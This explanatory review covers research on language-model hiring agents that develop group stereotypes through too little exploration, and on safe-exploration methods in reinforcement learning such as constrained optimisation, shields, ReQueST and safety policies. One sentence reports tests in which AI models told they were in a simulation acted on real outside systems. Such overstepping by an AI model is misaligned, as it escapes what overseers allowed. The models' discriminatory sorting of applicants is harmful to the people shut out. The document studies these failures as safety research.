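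The model's weights do not change during the game, so it learns only from the earlier rounds, which stay in the conversation. A model could learn in the same way from business software that keeps a log of past decisions in the prompt.

*AI招聘最隐蔽的偏见* (快刀青衣, 2026), a commentary for the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells an example from the paper. A model hires an Aima as a teacher, and the hire fails. It infers that Aimas may be better at physical work and hires one to collect rubbish, which succeeds. From these two results the model infers what Aimas are good at, and it picks a Reku when the next vacancy is for a doctor.

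To measure this sorting, Wu and colleagues divided the 20 jobs into the same four classes as in the human study: high or low competence, combined with high or low warmth. For each group, let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of its hires that went into each class. The spread of those hires is their entropy:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

Entropy is 2 if a group's hires are divided equally among the four classes, 1 if they are divided equally between two, and 0 if they all fall into one. The stratification index is the amount by which entropy falls short of its maximum:

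stratification index = average over runs of [2 − average over groups of H(p)]

The index is 0 if every group is spread evenly across the four classes of job and 2 if every group is confined to one class. The researchers ran each model 30 times under each type of prompt. The last column below gives a simple pattern that would produce each score, in which one class has most of a group's hires and the other three share the rest equally.

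| Who makes the choices | Stratification index | Share of a group's hires in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 | 90% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Random assignment scores 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten hires, which rarely divide evenly among four classes. This affects how large the relative gap between models and people appears. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, reports that the models scored 65 per cent higher than people (1.39 against 0.84). Subtracting the chance score from both leaves 1.14 for the models and 0.59 for people, so by this measure the models stratified nearly twice as much as people.

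The leading models' scores ranged from 0.89 to 1.79. Qwen 2.5 72B had the lowest score, which is about the human level, when it reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest when it had to answer without reasoning first.

The effect does not depend on the story about Toma City or on the points. Wu and colleagues gave five models two other tasks that awarded no points. The average score was 1.13 when the models placed refugees in Canadian cities and 1.26 when they assigned conscripts to military camps. The researchers also ran GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash inside ReAct, a common agent framework that alternates reasoning with tool use, and the scores were 1.11 and 1.42.

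### Why newer models scored worse

In every model family that Wu and colleagues tested, newer and larger models stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku, so Haiku scored below 0.23, about the same as random assignment.

The models that did best on BBQ, the question-answering test of stereotypes described earlier, tended to stratify most in the hiring game. Each BBQ question stands alone, so the model never acts on a belief it has formed from its own results. A firm that chose its hiring agent by BBQ score might pick one of the models most prone to stratifying.

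*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the paper's explanation that better models draw more precise inferences from past outcomes. A weak model may hardly use the earlier rounds, so its choices look random and its score is low. This low score doesn't show that the model is fair, because it would also ignore real evidence about an applicant. A stronger model hires another Weki janitor after the last one did well. Its inference from such a small sample is poor, but it is at least responding to the feedback.

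The newest models in the experiment, such as o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came out in 2025, and their developers have since released several more capable generations. If the trend continued, today's models would stratify even more. But they might instead have become capable enough to avoid generalising from a handful of results. Only running the game again with the newer models would show which is true.

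### Were the stereotypes formed in the game?

A model might have associated "Tufa" with high-status work before the game began, perhaps because of how the name sounds or because it comes first in the prompt. Wu and colleagues tested for this by comparing runs. A model with an existing association should assign the same groups to the same jobs every time, while associations formed from lucky and unlucky hires should differ from run to run.

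The measure of this difference is 0 if a group's pattern of jobs is identical in every run, and it rises as the pattern varies more between runs. The models averaged 0.52, slightly higher than the 0.47 for people. Most of the stereotypes therefore seem to have formed during the game.

Claude Sonnet 4 fits that reading less well. Its run-to-run difference was only 0.30 when it answered without reasoning, but 0.61 when it reasoned first. Every other combination of model and prompt fell between 0.45 and 0.61. In a further experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, and used jobs that people stereotypically associate with each. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again stratified heavily, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52, but their run-to-run differences were only 0.14 to 0.30. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models were mostly reproducing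 existing associations. Claude's 0.30 with invented groups is at the top of that range, so some of its very high stratification without reasoning probably came from associations it already had.

Interpreting the measure also requires knowing the amount of stratification. If a model assigned each group to a single class of jobs, chosen at random in each run, two runs would match a quarter of the time and the measure would be about 0.75. The o3 model separated the groups almost completely but scored only 0.48, which suggests that it too repeated some of its pattern across runs.

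As a second check, the researchers asked five of the models to fill a single vacancy in a fresh conversation, 20 times for each of the 20 jobs, so the models had no feedback to learn from. The stratification index for each model's 400 pooled choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. The researchers argue that the models had no initial associations because all the scores were below the random baseline of 0.25. But that baseline is for 40 hires, and chance produces much less stratification in a larger sample, only about 0.02 for 400 choices spread fairly evenly over the groups. Most of the models that reasoned first scored close to this. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning again had the highest score, 0.23, and Qwen without reasoning scored 0.19.

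These starting associations were weak compared with the leading models' final scores of 0.89 to 1.83, so the main finding holds for most of the models. The game may still have amplified some of these associations, much as the simulated agent with a favourable prior settled faster on the group it already preferred.

### Attempts to make the models explore

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the stratification, and the failures help to show what causes it.

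Making a model's answers more random by raising its temperature helped little. Temperature controls how often a model picks a word other than the likeliest one. Raising it to 1.5 made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick, and brought Qwen down only to 0.91. This may be because a model that gives "Tufa" a probability of 99.9 per cent will still nearly always answer "Tufa" at a higher temperature. Thompson sampling is random in a more useful way, because the agent varies its choices most where it has the least evidence.

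Reasoning before each answer lowered most models' scores, though often not by a statistically significant amount. The two models built for reasoning, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, scored 1.83 and 1.41. Reasoning had worked much better against the inherited stereotypes that Apsel and Jones tested, at least in GPT and Claude, probably because a model can recognise those as stereotypes. When a model has just inferred from apparent evidence that "Wekis make good janitors", nothing marks that conclusion as a stereotype.

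When the researchers lowered the chance of success from 90 to 10 per cent, some models stratified less, and GPT-4o came close to random assignment. The theory predicts this because an agent whose hires mostly fail finds no group that reliably succeeds, so it keeps trying others. Few employers would want such a low success rate, though. In a more realistic version, the chance of success varied by job between 6 and 87 per cent, based on GPT-4o's own estimates of how many people could do each job. GPT-4o scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

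Adding facts about the candidates also helped. In the refugee task, the average index fell by the following amounts:

| Facts added | Fall in the index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Shape of a tattoo | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues interpret the larger effect of age and education as a sign that models respond to a fact's relevance. But mentioning the shape of a refugee's tattoo had about three quarters of the effect of mentioning education, even though it has no bearing on whether the refugee will settle well in Winnipeg. The index measures only sorting by ethnic group, so it would also improve if a model stopped sorting people by ethnicity and sorted them by tattoo instead, as some models may have done. The same could happen with age or education. Anyone who uses extra facts to reduce a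 gender gap should therefore also check whether those facts create gaps of their own.

The researchers tried telling the models to "be fair", describing fairness as one of the models' own values, and describing the city as one that values diversity. These prompts sometimes reduced stratification, but by much less than the last method, which changed the models' objective.

### A bonus for variety

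In the last method, the mayor pays extra for variety. Each hire earns

reward = success (1 or 0) + 1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of people from the same group whom the model has already hired for that class of jobs. The first Tufa in a class earns a bonus of 1, the second a half and the third a third.

Suppose a model has hired four Tufas and no Rekus for the class of jobs that includes doctors, and estimates a success rate of 0.9 for Tufas and 0.5 for Rekus. With the exploration bonus added, another Tufa has an expected value of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and a Reku has 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the model should hire a Reku. Without the bonus, it would hire another Tufa.

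The incentive to spread hires across groups is large over a whole game. With ten vacancies in each class and a 90 per cent success rate, a model can expect 36 points from successful hires however it chooses. The bonuses add about 12 points if it fills each class from a single group, and about 27 if it divides each class as evenly as possible among the groups.

Almost every model responded to the bonus. Except for Gemini, the models generally scored below both random assignment and people who played for the same bonus, where lower is better. They could beat random assignment because the bonus rewards an even spread, and random choices leave some clumping.

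Like an upper confidence bound, the variety bonus favours options the agent has rarely tried. But it depends only on how often the agent has tried an option, not on how uncertain the agent is about the result, so it is the same whether or not a hire teaches the agent anything. In a game of 40 rounds with 16 combinations of group and job class, the average combination gets only two or three hires, so the bonus remains large throughout. The experiment shows that models will pursue variety when rewarded for it, but it is much weaker evidence that they become better at judging how little they know.

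Wu and colleagues point out that all the groups in Toma City are equally good at every job, so the bonus doesn't reduce the number of successful hires there. If one group really does better in some jobs, for instance because more of its members have the relevant education, enforced variety can reduce that number. The researchers confirmed this in a version where each group was best suited to a different class of jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that in each class the four groups succeed 90, 85, 80 and 75 per cent of the time. Always hiring the best group would give 36 successes in 40 rounds, and dividing the posts equally would give 33. An employer usually doesn't know beforehand which situation it is in, and needs to explore to find out.

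### Greedy behaviour in bandit problems

The hiring game alone cannot show that models explore too little, because when all the groups are equal, an agent loses nothing by sticking with the first one that works. Bandit problems in which some options are better than others provide better evidence.

Wu and colleagues cite several such studies, including *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025). A greedy agent only exploits what it already knows, without exploring. Schmied and colleagues found that language models tend to fixate on the first option that brings a reward, even when another would bring more.

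When success is common, a greedy agent usually stays with the first group it picks. Suppose an agent starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every group, picks one at random and leaves it only if its estimate drops below 0.5, which happens only if failures at some point outnumber successes. With a 90 per cent success rate, the probability of this ever happening is 0.1 / 0.9, or one in nine, so the agent has an eight-in-nine chance of staying with its first group for good. A Thompson-sampling agent would still pick a different group half the time after two successes.

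Training can change this behaviour, though not always for the better. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on their own written reasoning about decisions, and the models explored more. But *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that language models trained on bandit problems often achieved lower regret by playing more greedily. They did better on average than untrained models, yet were more likely to stop exploring early and get stuck with a bad option. A developer who looked only at average regret would see an improvement and could miss the runs in which the hiring agent gets stuck and shuts out a group.

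Wu and colleagues also tested whether models could discover real differences between groups. They gave each group a 90 per cent success rate in one class of jobs and 85, 80 and 75 per cent in the others, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash which group was best at each class. The models were right 26.3 per cent of the time after 40 rounds and 26.2 per cent after 80, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

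Any learner would find this task hard. An agent that divided 80 hires equally would have five results for each combination of group and job class. If it named the group with the best record, it would be right only about 39 per cent of the time. The models did worse than such an agent could have done and gained nothing from the additional rounds, but most of their errors would have been hard to avoid. An agent needs several hundred results for each group to tell a success rate of 90 per cent from one of 85 with any confidence. A firm that hires ten people a month would take years to collect them.

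### From invented groups to gender

None of these experiments tested whether exploring too little creates or preserves a gender stereotype, so applying their results to women and men is an inference. Bai and Wu and their colleagues invented the groups so that nobody would already have beliefs about them.

Neither Thompson sampling nor a greedy rule uses the meaning of a group's name, so it is fairly safe to infer that an agent that knew only applicants' gender could fall into the same pattern. In real hiring, though, the agent also has a CV, and the refugee experiment suggests that richer information weakens sorting by group. Real feedback is also slower and noisier than a point after every decision, and hires fail more often than one time in ten.

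The other difficulty is that models already associate gender with occupations. In the experiment with real racial labels, the stereotypes were mostly familiar ones and changed little from run to run. Gender stereotypes would probably follow the same pattern, in which case the agent's first few hires would matter less than what it had learned in training. The agent could then keep an initial preference for men as mechanics, for the same reason as the simulated agent that started with a prior in favour of one group.

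Researchers could test this by running the hiring game with jobs at which men and women are equally likely to succeed, and starting some runs with a record of successful hires that contradicts the stereotype. If the model still assigned jobs by gender despite that record, the inherited association would be the main problem. If it stopped, more exploration could have corrected the association.

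## How safe-exploration methods limit harm during learning

More exploration can correct a false belief, but every trial puts someone at risk. Engineers faced this problem early with robots and model helicopters, and most safe-exploration methods come from that work.

### What the methods are meant to prevent

Some mistakes are irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a skier who avoids a slope because the valley below has no lift back up. The proofs that earlier exploration algorithms learn efficiently assumed that an agent can get from any situation to any other. They therefore do not apply to a helicopter, which cannot take off again after a crash.

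Other mistakes are so rare that an average hides them. Suppose a setting on a power grid gains 1 point a day but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout that costs 5,000 points. The expected gain is

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 5,000 ≈ 0.5

so an agent that maximises expected reward will use the setting every day. Amodei and colleagues review methods that replace the average with a different goal. An agent can maximise its worst-case result, keep the probability of a very bad result below some level, or accept a lower average in return for less variation.

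Learning also causes smaller harms that add up. A robot arm may knock into things thousands of times before it learns not to, and a test after training will not show how many collisions there were.

### A reward to raise and a cost to limit

The usual way to state the problem is as a constrained decision problem, or constrained Markov decision process. Each action can bring a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to

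maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is a limit that a person chooses. For the hiring agent, the reward could be the performance ratings, and the cost could be 1 whenever the agent puts someone without a safety certificate in charge of machinery. A designer can add more costs, each with its own limit.

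OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains why it helps to separate task rewards from safety requirements, using a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and sets it too low, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

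A fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour can be very hard to set. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle and penalised it for leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot left the safe area very often. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

The limit in a constrained problem usually applies to an average. Suppose the limit, d, is 25 unsafe steps per episode, where an episode is one attempt at a task and lasts 1,000 steps. An agent that completes 39 episodes safely and spends all of the fortieth in a danger zone averages 25, so it meets the limit. Designers who worry about rare disasters can instead limit the probability of a bad episode, the average number of unsafe steps in the worst few episodes, or the expected number of unsafe steps in every situation.

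### How a Lagrange multiplier sets the fine

The adjustable fine is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Training alternates between two steps. First the agent changes its policy to increase reward − λ × cost. Then the program measures the cost and updates the fine:

new λ = max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d))

The number α controls how fast the fine changes. The fine rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, but never becomes negative.

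In an invented example, a car can drive fast, which earns 100 points a day and causes 10 minor collisions, or carefully, which earns 80 points and causes one. The limit is two collisions a day, α is 0.1 and the fine, λ, starts at zero. Careful driving becomes the better choice when 80 − λ exceeds 100 − 10λ, which happens once the fine is above about 2.22 points per collision.

| Day | Fine | Driving | Collisions | Change in the fine |
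|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 10 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Fast | 10 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | Fast | 10 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | Careful | 1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2.3 | Careful | 1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 2.2 | Fast | 10 | +0.8 |
| 7 | 3.0 | Careful | 1 | −0.1 |

The car has 30 collisions in the first three days, when the limit allows six. From day 6 onwards, it repeats a nine-day cycle of one day of fast driving and eight of careful driving. Each cycle has 18 collisions, which averages two a day. The car now meets the limit on average but still exceeds it one day in every nine.

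Real policies change more gradually than this, but the delay still occurs. Achiam and colleagues note that this method guarantees only that the policy at the end of training respects the limit. Starting with a very high fine does not solve the problem. When they tried a starting value of 1,000 on their simplest robot, it stayed within the limit but could earn much less reward. The fine also falls during training, and the agent may then learn something that raises the cost faster than the fine can rise. In one of their experiments, the four-legged robot kept roughly to the limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then the cost rose sharply.

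Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the delay to the way the fine accumulates. It is a running total of past violations, so it stays low when a violation begins and remains high after the violation has stopped. They borrowed a remedy from control engineering and added two terms:

λ = a × (sum of past excess costs) + b × (current excess cost) + c × (how fast the cost is rising)

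The constants a, b and c set the strength of each term, and the fine still cannot fall below zero. In one test with a four-legged robot, the cost swung throughout training under the usual rule, while the new rule damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations. Stooke and colleagues also note that proofs that the usual method eventually works assume the fine changes more slowly than the policy. When the fine changes slowly, many updates can break the limit before it adjusts.

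### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted a method that respects the limit at every update, so they developed constrained policy optimisation, or CPO. At each update, the program:

1. runs the current policy and records the rewards and costs;
2. estimates how small changes to the policy would affect both;
3. picks the change with the highest estimated reward, among those that keep the estimated cost within d and the new policy within a distance δ of the old one;
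4. if no such change exists, ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces cost.

The distance compares how likely the two policies are to take each action. It has to be small because the estimates come from data that the old policy collected and become unreliable for a policy that behaves very differently. CPO also recalculates the penalty from scratch at each update, so the penalty does not lag behind.

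Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost cannot exceed the limit by more than a certain amount:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight. The term ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all situations, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

The guarantee can be very weak. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the formula allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the highest possible discounted total is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. The formula explains why small changes are safer than large ones, but only experiments can show how well CPO keeps to a limit in practice.

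In the first experiments, simulated robots ran in circles or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept their unsafe behavior close to the allowed limit, while the multiplier method often overshot or undershot it. In most of these tests, the researchers added a safety margin by also counting the agent's predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state toward the limit.

### Safety Gym and the harm done during training

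Two years later, the ranking reversed on a harder set of tests called Safety Gym. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced the benchmark. It has 18 tasks with safety costs, in which one of three simulated robots has to reach a place, press a button or push a box without entering danger zones or hitting fragile or moving objects. The layout changes every episode, so a robot cannot memorise a safe route. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the safety cost, and the researchers set the limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode.

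They measured the reward and cost of the finished policy, and the average cost per step throughout training. This table gives the averages over all 18 tasks, as percentages of the result for PPO, a standard learning method that ignores the costs. TRPO is another standard method.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
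| TRPO with a multiplier | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The multiplier methods ended up close to the limit but earned much less reward. CPO kept most of the reward but exceeded the limit on almost every task. Ray and colleagues attribute this to errors in CPO's approximations, which presumably matter more on harder tasks. Their version of CPO also left out the predictor that had served as a safety margin in the earlier tests, so the results are not fully comparable.

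An agent can also keep its cost low by learning to do very little. Without a cost limit, Doggo, the four-legged robot, learned to walk and complete its tasks. On the same tasks, PPO with a multiplier came close to the limit but earned none of the reward that ordinary PPO earned, and TRPO with a multiplier earned 5 per cent of it.

The researchers trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps each, so even a robot that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 unsafe steps per thousand would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps during training. Those steps do no harm in a simulator, but they would be unacceptable from an agent learning to operate real machinery or assess real job applicants.

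The average cost per step also does not show how the unsafe steps are spread out. A robot that brushes against an obstacle 100 separate times has the same average as one that spends 100 steps in a row in a danger zone. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore proposes measuring the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps.

Later work has mostly extended this approach. Stooke and colleagues used their faster-reacting penalty and reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time. *GUARD* (2023) built a broader benchmark on top of Safety Gym. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from CPO's small, bounded updates, although CPO performed poorly in 2019.

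According to Ray and colleagues, standard methods that learn only from their latest trials have a basic limit, because an agent has to keep having unsafe experiences to learn what to avoid. An agent can avoid those experiences only if its knowledge of danger comes from another source, such as an engineer's model, a sensor, a simulator or a person.

### Staying where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only where it is likely to be able to get back. The designer chooses a home position and a safety level, such as 90 per cent. A plan is acceptable if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get home with at least that probability. The agent then repeats four steps:

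1. It updates its beliefs about the environment from what it has observed.
2. It works out the best way home from every position, and the chance that this would succeed.
3. It chooses the plan that explores most while keeping the chance of return high enough.
4. It takes one step of that plan and starts again.

In one example, an agent moves over squares of different heights. It can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time. Moving east would reveal a lot of new ground, but the agent might not be able to return. An unseen square has five possible heights, and one of them would block the way back, so the chance of return is 80 per cent. An agent with a safety level of 100 per cent therefore stays where it is.

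The agent needs a single plan for getting home that works in enough of the possible environments, not just the knowledge that some way home exists. Suppose the exit is equally likely to be above the agent or to its left, and the agent must choose a direction before it can find out which. It can be certain that there is a way out and still have only a 50 per cent chance of taking it.

Finding out whether any acceptable plan exists can take an impractical amount of computation, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace the exact condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. The stricter condition keeps the guarantee but makes the agent too cautious. In the example with the squares, it raises the estimated risk of getting stuck from 20 to 40 per cent.

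They also simulated a rover on a real map of Mars, covering two square kilometres. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees. After 15,000 steps, they measured how much it had reduced the uncertainty in its map:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the other rovers learned more than twice as much because it could keep moving.

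The guarantee depends on the agent having correct beliefs about the environment. The agent must also be able to learn about a place before it goes there. The rover could do so by measuring slopes from a distance, but an agent that learns about a place only by entering it gets no warning.

More fundamentally, Ray and colleagues object that the rule excludes good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Removing a tumour, for instance, is irreversible. The rule also requires only that the agent can return, and other people may not be able to. Someone a firm wrongly rejected cannot get back the months without work, even if the firm fills next month's posts differently.

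### Widening a set of safe actions

SafeOpt, a method for bandit problems, starts from at least one action already known to be safe and gradually adds others. It relies on the assumption that similar actions have similar effects.

Suppose engineers want to run a robot arm faster, but it must not shake by more than 10 millimetres. They know that at 1.0 metres per second it shakes by at most 5 millimetres, and they assume that each extra 0.1 metres per second adds at most 2 millimetres. The agent can then reason as follows:

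1. At 1.2 metres per second, the arm would shake by at most 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 millimetres, so that speed is safe to try. At 1.3 the upper limit would be 11, so the agent does not try it.
2. The agent runs the arm at 1.2 metres per second and finds that it shakes by at most 6.5 millimetres.
3. The upper limit at 1.3 metres per second is now 8.5 millimetres, so the agent adds that speed to the safe set. At 1.4 it is still 10.5.

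In practice, measurements are noisy, so the agent uses confidence bounds. It focuses its trials on safe actions whose results could improve its performance or extend the safe set.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extended this approach from single choices to an agent that moves around, such as a rover on an unfamiliar map. The rover's position affects which moves it can make next, so the method combines the widening safe set with a requirement, like Moldovan and Abbeel's, that the rover can get back.

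The method fails if the effects change more abruptly than the engineers assumed. If the arm starts to vibrate violently at exactly 1.3 metres per second, the calculation above will still classify that speed as safe. The agent can also miss good actions that lie beyond a dangerous range. An arm that shakes badly between 1.4 and 1.6 metres per second but runs smoothly at 1.8 will never reach the higher speed, because the agent extends its safe set only from actions already in it. In hiring, the same rule could keep an agent from choosing candidates from groups on which it has little data.

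### Shields that block an action

A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent carries it out. In the strictest version, engineers give the shield a list of forbidden states and a model of what each action can lead to. The shield computes in advance the set of safe states, from which the agent can still avoid the forbidden ones. If the agent proposes an action that could take it outside this set, the shield substitutes one that keeps it inside. As long as the model is correct, the agent will never enter a forbidden state, whatever learning method it uses.

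Amodei and colleagues describe a simple relative of this method, a robot helicopter hard-coded to gain height whenever it gets too close to the ground. They note that hard-coding such rules works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. A firm could block its hiring agent from assigning an uncertified person to a crane, since it can check the certificate. But nobody can list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid.

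When engineers have no reliable model, the shield can use a safety critic, a neural network trained to score how safe each action is. The agent can be harmed if the critic misses a danger, and false alarms can stop it from completing its task.

Doan, Le and Ta (2025), in *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning*, traced many false alarms to a rule in an earlier method. The rule treats an action as unsafe if its score is below the average for that situation. For example, if turning left, turning right and going forward score 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the average is 0.95, so the rule treats turning left as unsafe, even in an empty room where all three actions are safe.

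Their remedy is to have the agent remember the situations in which it ran into trouble and compare each new situation with a sample of them. If the new situation is similar, the agent applies the rule about scores. Otherwise it acts freely. The researchers tested this on small grid worlds in which an agent has to cross lava and earns a reward only at the far corner. They report that their method led to better exploration and more efficient learning than the methods they compared it with.

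Even the extra check can classify an unfamiliar danger as safe, because the danger does not resemble anything in the agent's memory of past trouble.

### Imagined behaviour that a person labels

A person can often tell that an action would be dangerous without seeing anyone try it. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes ReQueST, a method that uses this ability. In earlier methods, people judged what an agent had already done, so the agent had to enter an unsafe state before anyone could label it.

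ReQueST starts with a model that predicts what each action will lead to, which it learns from random behaviour or from safe demonstrations. The program uses this model to invent sequences of behaviour, and a person gives a reward to each step. From those labels, the program trains several networks to predict the person's rewards. It invents behaviour of four kinds:

- behaviour on which the networks disagree most, since a label there teaches them most;
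- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, in case the networks have wrongly learned to reward something bad;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

Once the person is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts to act. It uses the same model to look ahead and choose actions with high predicted rewards.

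In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started from one corner in training and from the opposite corner, near the trap, in the test. Agents that learned by acting found the goal quickly during training and never learned about the trap. ReQueST had generated situations in and around the trap and obtained labels for them, and its agent never entered the trap. In a car-racing game, ReQueST's agent also stayed on the road better than agents trained with the earlier methods.

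However, simulated users provided all the labels, so the tests do not show how accurately real people would label thousands of imagined steps. The method also depends on how well the model predicts the results of actions. If its training data included no icy roads, the imagined car will grip the road even in winter, and the person will approve driving that would cause a crash. DeepMind acknowledges that such models are hard to obtain for complex visual settings. Learning them safely is also difficult, because random behaviour can be dangerous and safe demonstrations contain little information about what happens when things go wrong.

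### Learning to stay safe before exploring

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) combines several of these ideas. Its agent has two policies. The first learns only to avoid mistakes, in a simulator where they do no harm and training can start from any position. The second then learns to reach targets, with the first ready to take over.

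At every step, networks trained alongside the safety policy estimate how long that policy would need to bring the agent back to a stable position, and how close it would come to failing. They use the average of the worst 10 per cent of estimates rather than the overall average. The safety policy takes control if the risk is above a threshold and gives it back when the risk is low enough.

The researchers used two simulated tasks in which doing nothing leads to failure. In the first, a cart has to move to a target while balancing a pole, and in the second, a drone has to fly to a target. In 12 runs of 500,000 steps each, the cart made between 0 and 27 mistakes, such as dropping the pole. In nine runs of a million steps each, the drone made at most seven. A standard method with no safety policy made far more mistakes on both tasks.

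The cart reached only about 70 per cent of its targets, compared with 98 per cent with the standard method, partly because some targets were close to the edge of the track. The drone reached almost as many targets as it did with the standard method, though its results varied more. With stricter thresholds, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few targets.

The number of mistakes depended heavily on the first stage. The researchers trained four safety policies for the cart. One led to no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another led to more than 25 in a single run. In every cart failure they examined, the safety policy was already in control when the pole fell, so the agent had recognised the danger too late.

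These counts are much lower than the hundreds of thousands of unsafe steps that Safety Gym's limit would allow. But they leave out the mistakes the safety policies made while being trained for 2 million steps or more beforehand. The later exploration also took place in simulation, so the experiment does not show what happens when the real machine behaves differently from the simulated one.

Amodei and colleagues recommend that agents learn about danger in simulation and then explore more cautiously in reality, but they expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary. People can be wrong about whether an agent is in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes tests in which its models were told they were in a simulation and then acted on real outside systems.

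### Whether noticing the unfamiliar makes agents safer

There is little direct evidence that detecting unfamiliar situations prevents accidents during learning, though some of the experiments above support the idea.

In a typical failure of the cart, the networks that estimated risk gave sharply different estimates shortly before the pole fell. Networks that start from different random values tend to agree on situations that were common in training and differ on others, so the disagreement suggests that the safety policy had little training in that situation. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using such disagreement as a signal to switch to the safety policy earlier. They did not test whether this would have prevented the failures, and the signal might have come too late, because it appeared only moments before the fall.

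DeepMind's trap experiment also supports the idea that noticing unfamiliar situations helps limit harm, since ReQueST searches for behaviour that is new or for which its networks' predictions differ. But it combines these searches with two others. When the researchers removed some kinds of imagined behaviour, how useful each kind was depended on the task and the amount of data, so the result does not isolate the effect of noticing unfamiliar situations.

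The opposite risk is that a safety check fails unnoticed on unfamiliar inputs. Amodei and colleagues warn about this for any check that depends on a trained model, such as one that uses camera images to determine whether a route is clear. If an image differs enough from the training data, the check may classify a blocked route as clear with high confidence.

A warning also helps only if the agent has something safe to do next. A car can usually stop, but a drone that switches off its rotors falls. Amodei and colleagues similarly note that an agent that asks a person what to do may need a safe way to wait for the answer. In hiring, rejecting an unfamiliar applicant may look safe for the firm, but it harms the applicant.

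### Safeguards that people did not use

All these methods assume that the safeguard will work as its designers intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) dispute this assumption, citing two fatal car crashes. In both cases a safeguard existed, but the people and companies involved did not use it as planned.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had put an operator in the car to take over in such cases, but the operator was looking at a phone. As a second safeguard, managers could review operators' behavior and intervene, but they rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at the company.

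The other crash happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a truck because the system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden Autopilot at any time but took no action. The investigators found that he relied on the system too much and did not understand its limits. Tesla monitored how drivers handled the steering wheel to check that they were paying attention, but this method was not effective.

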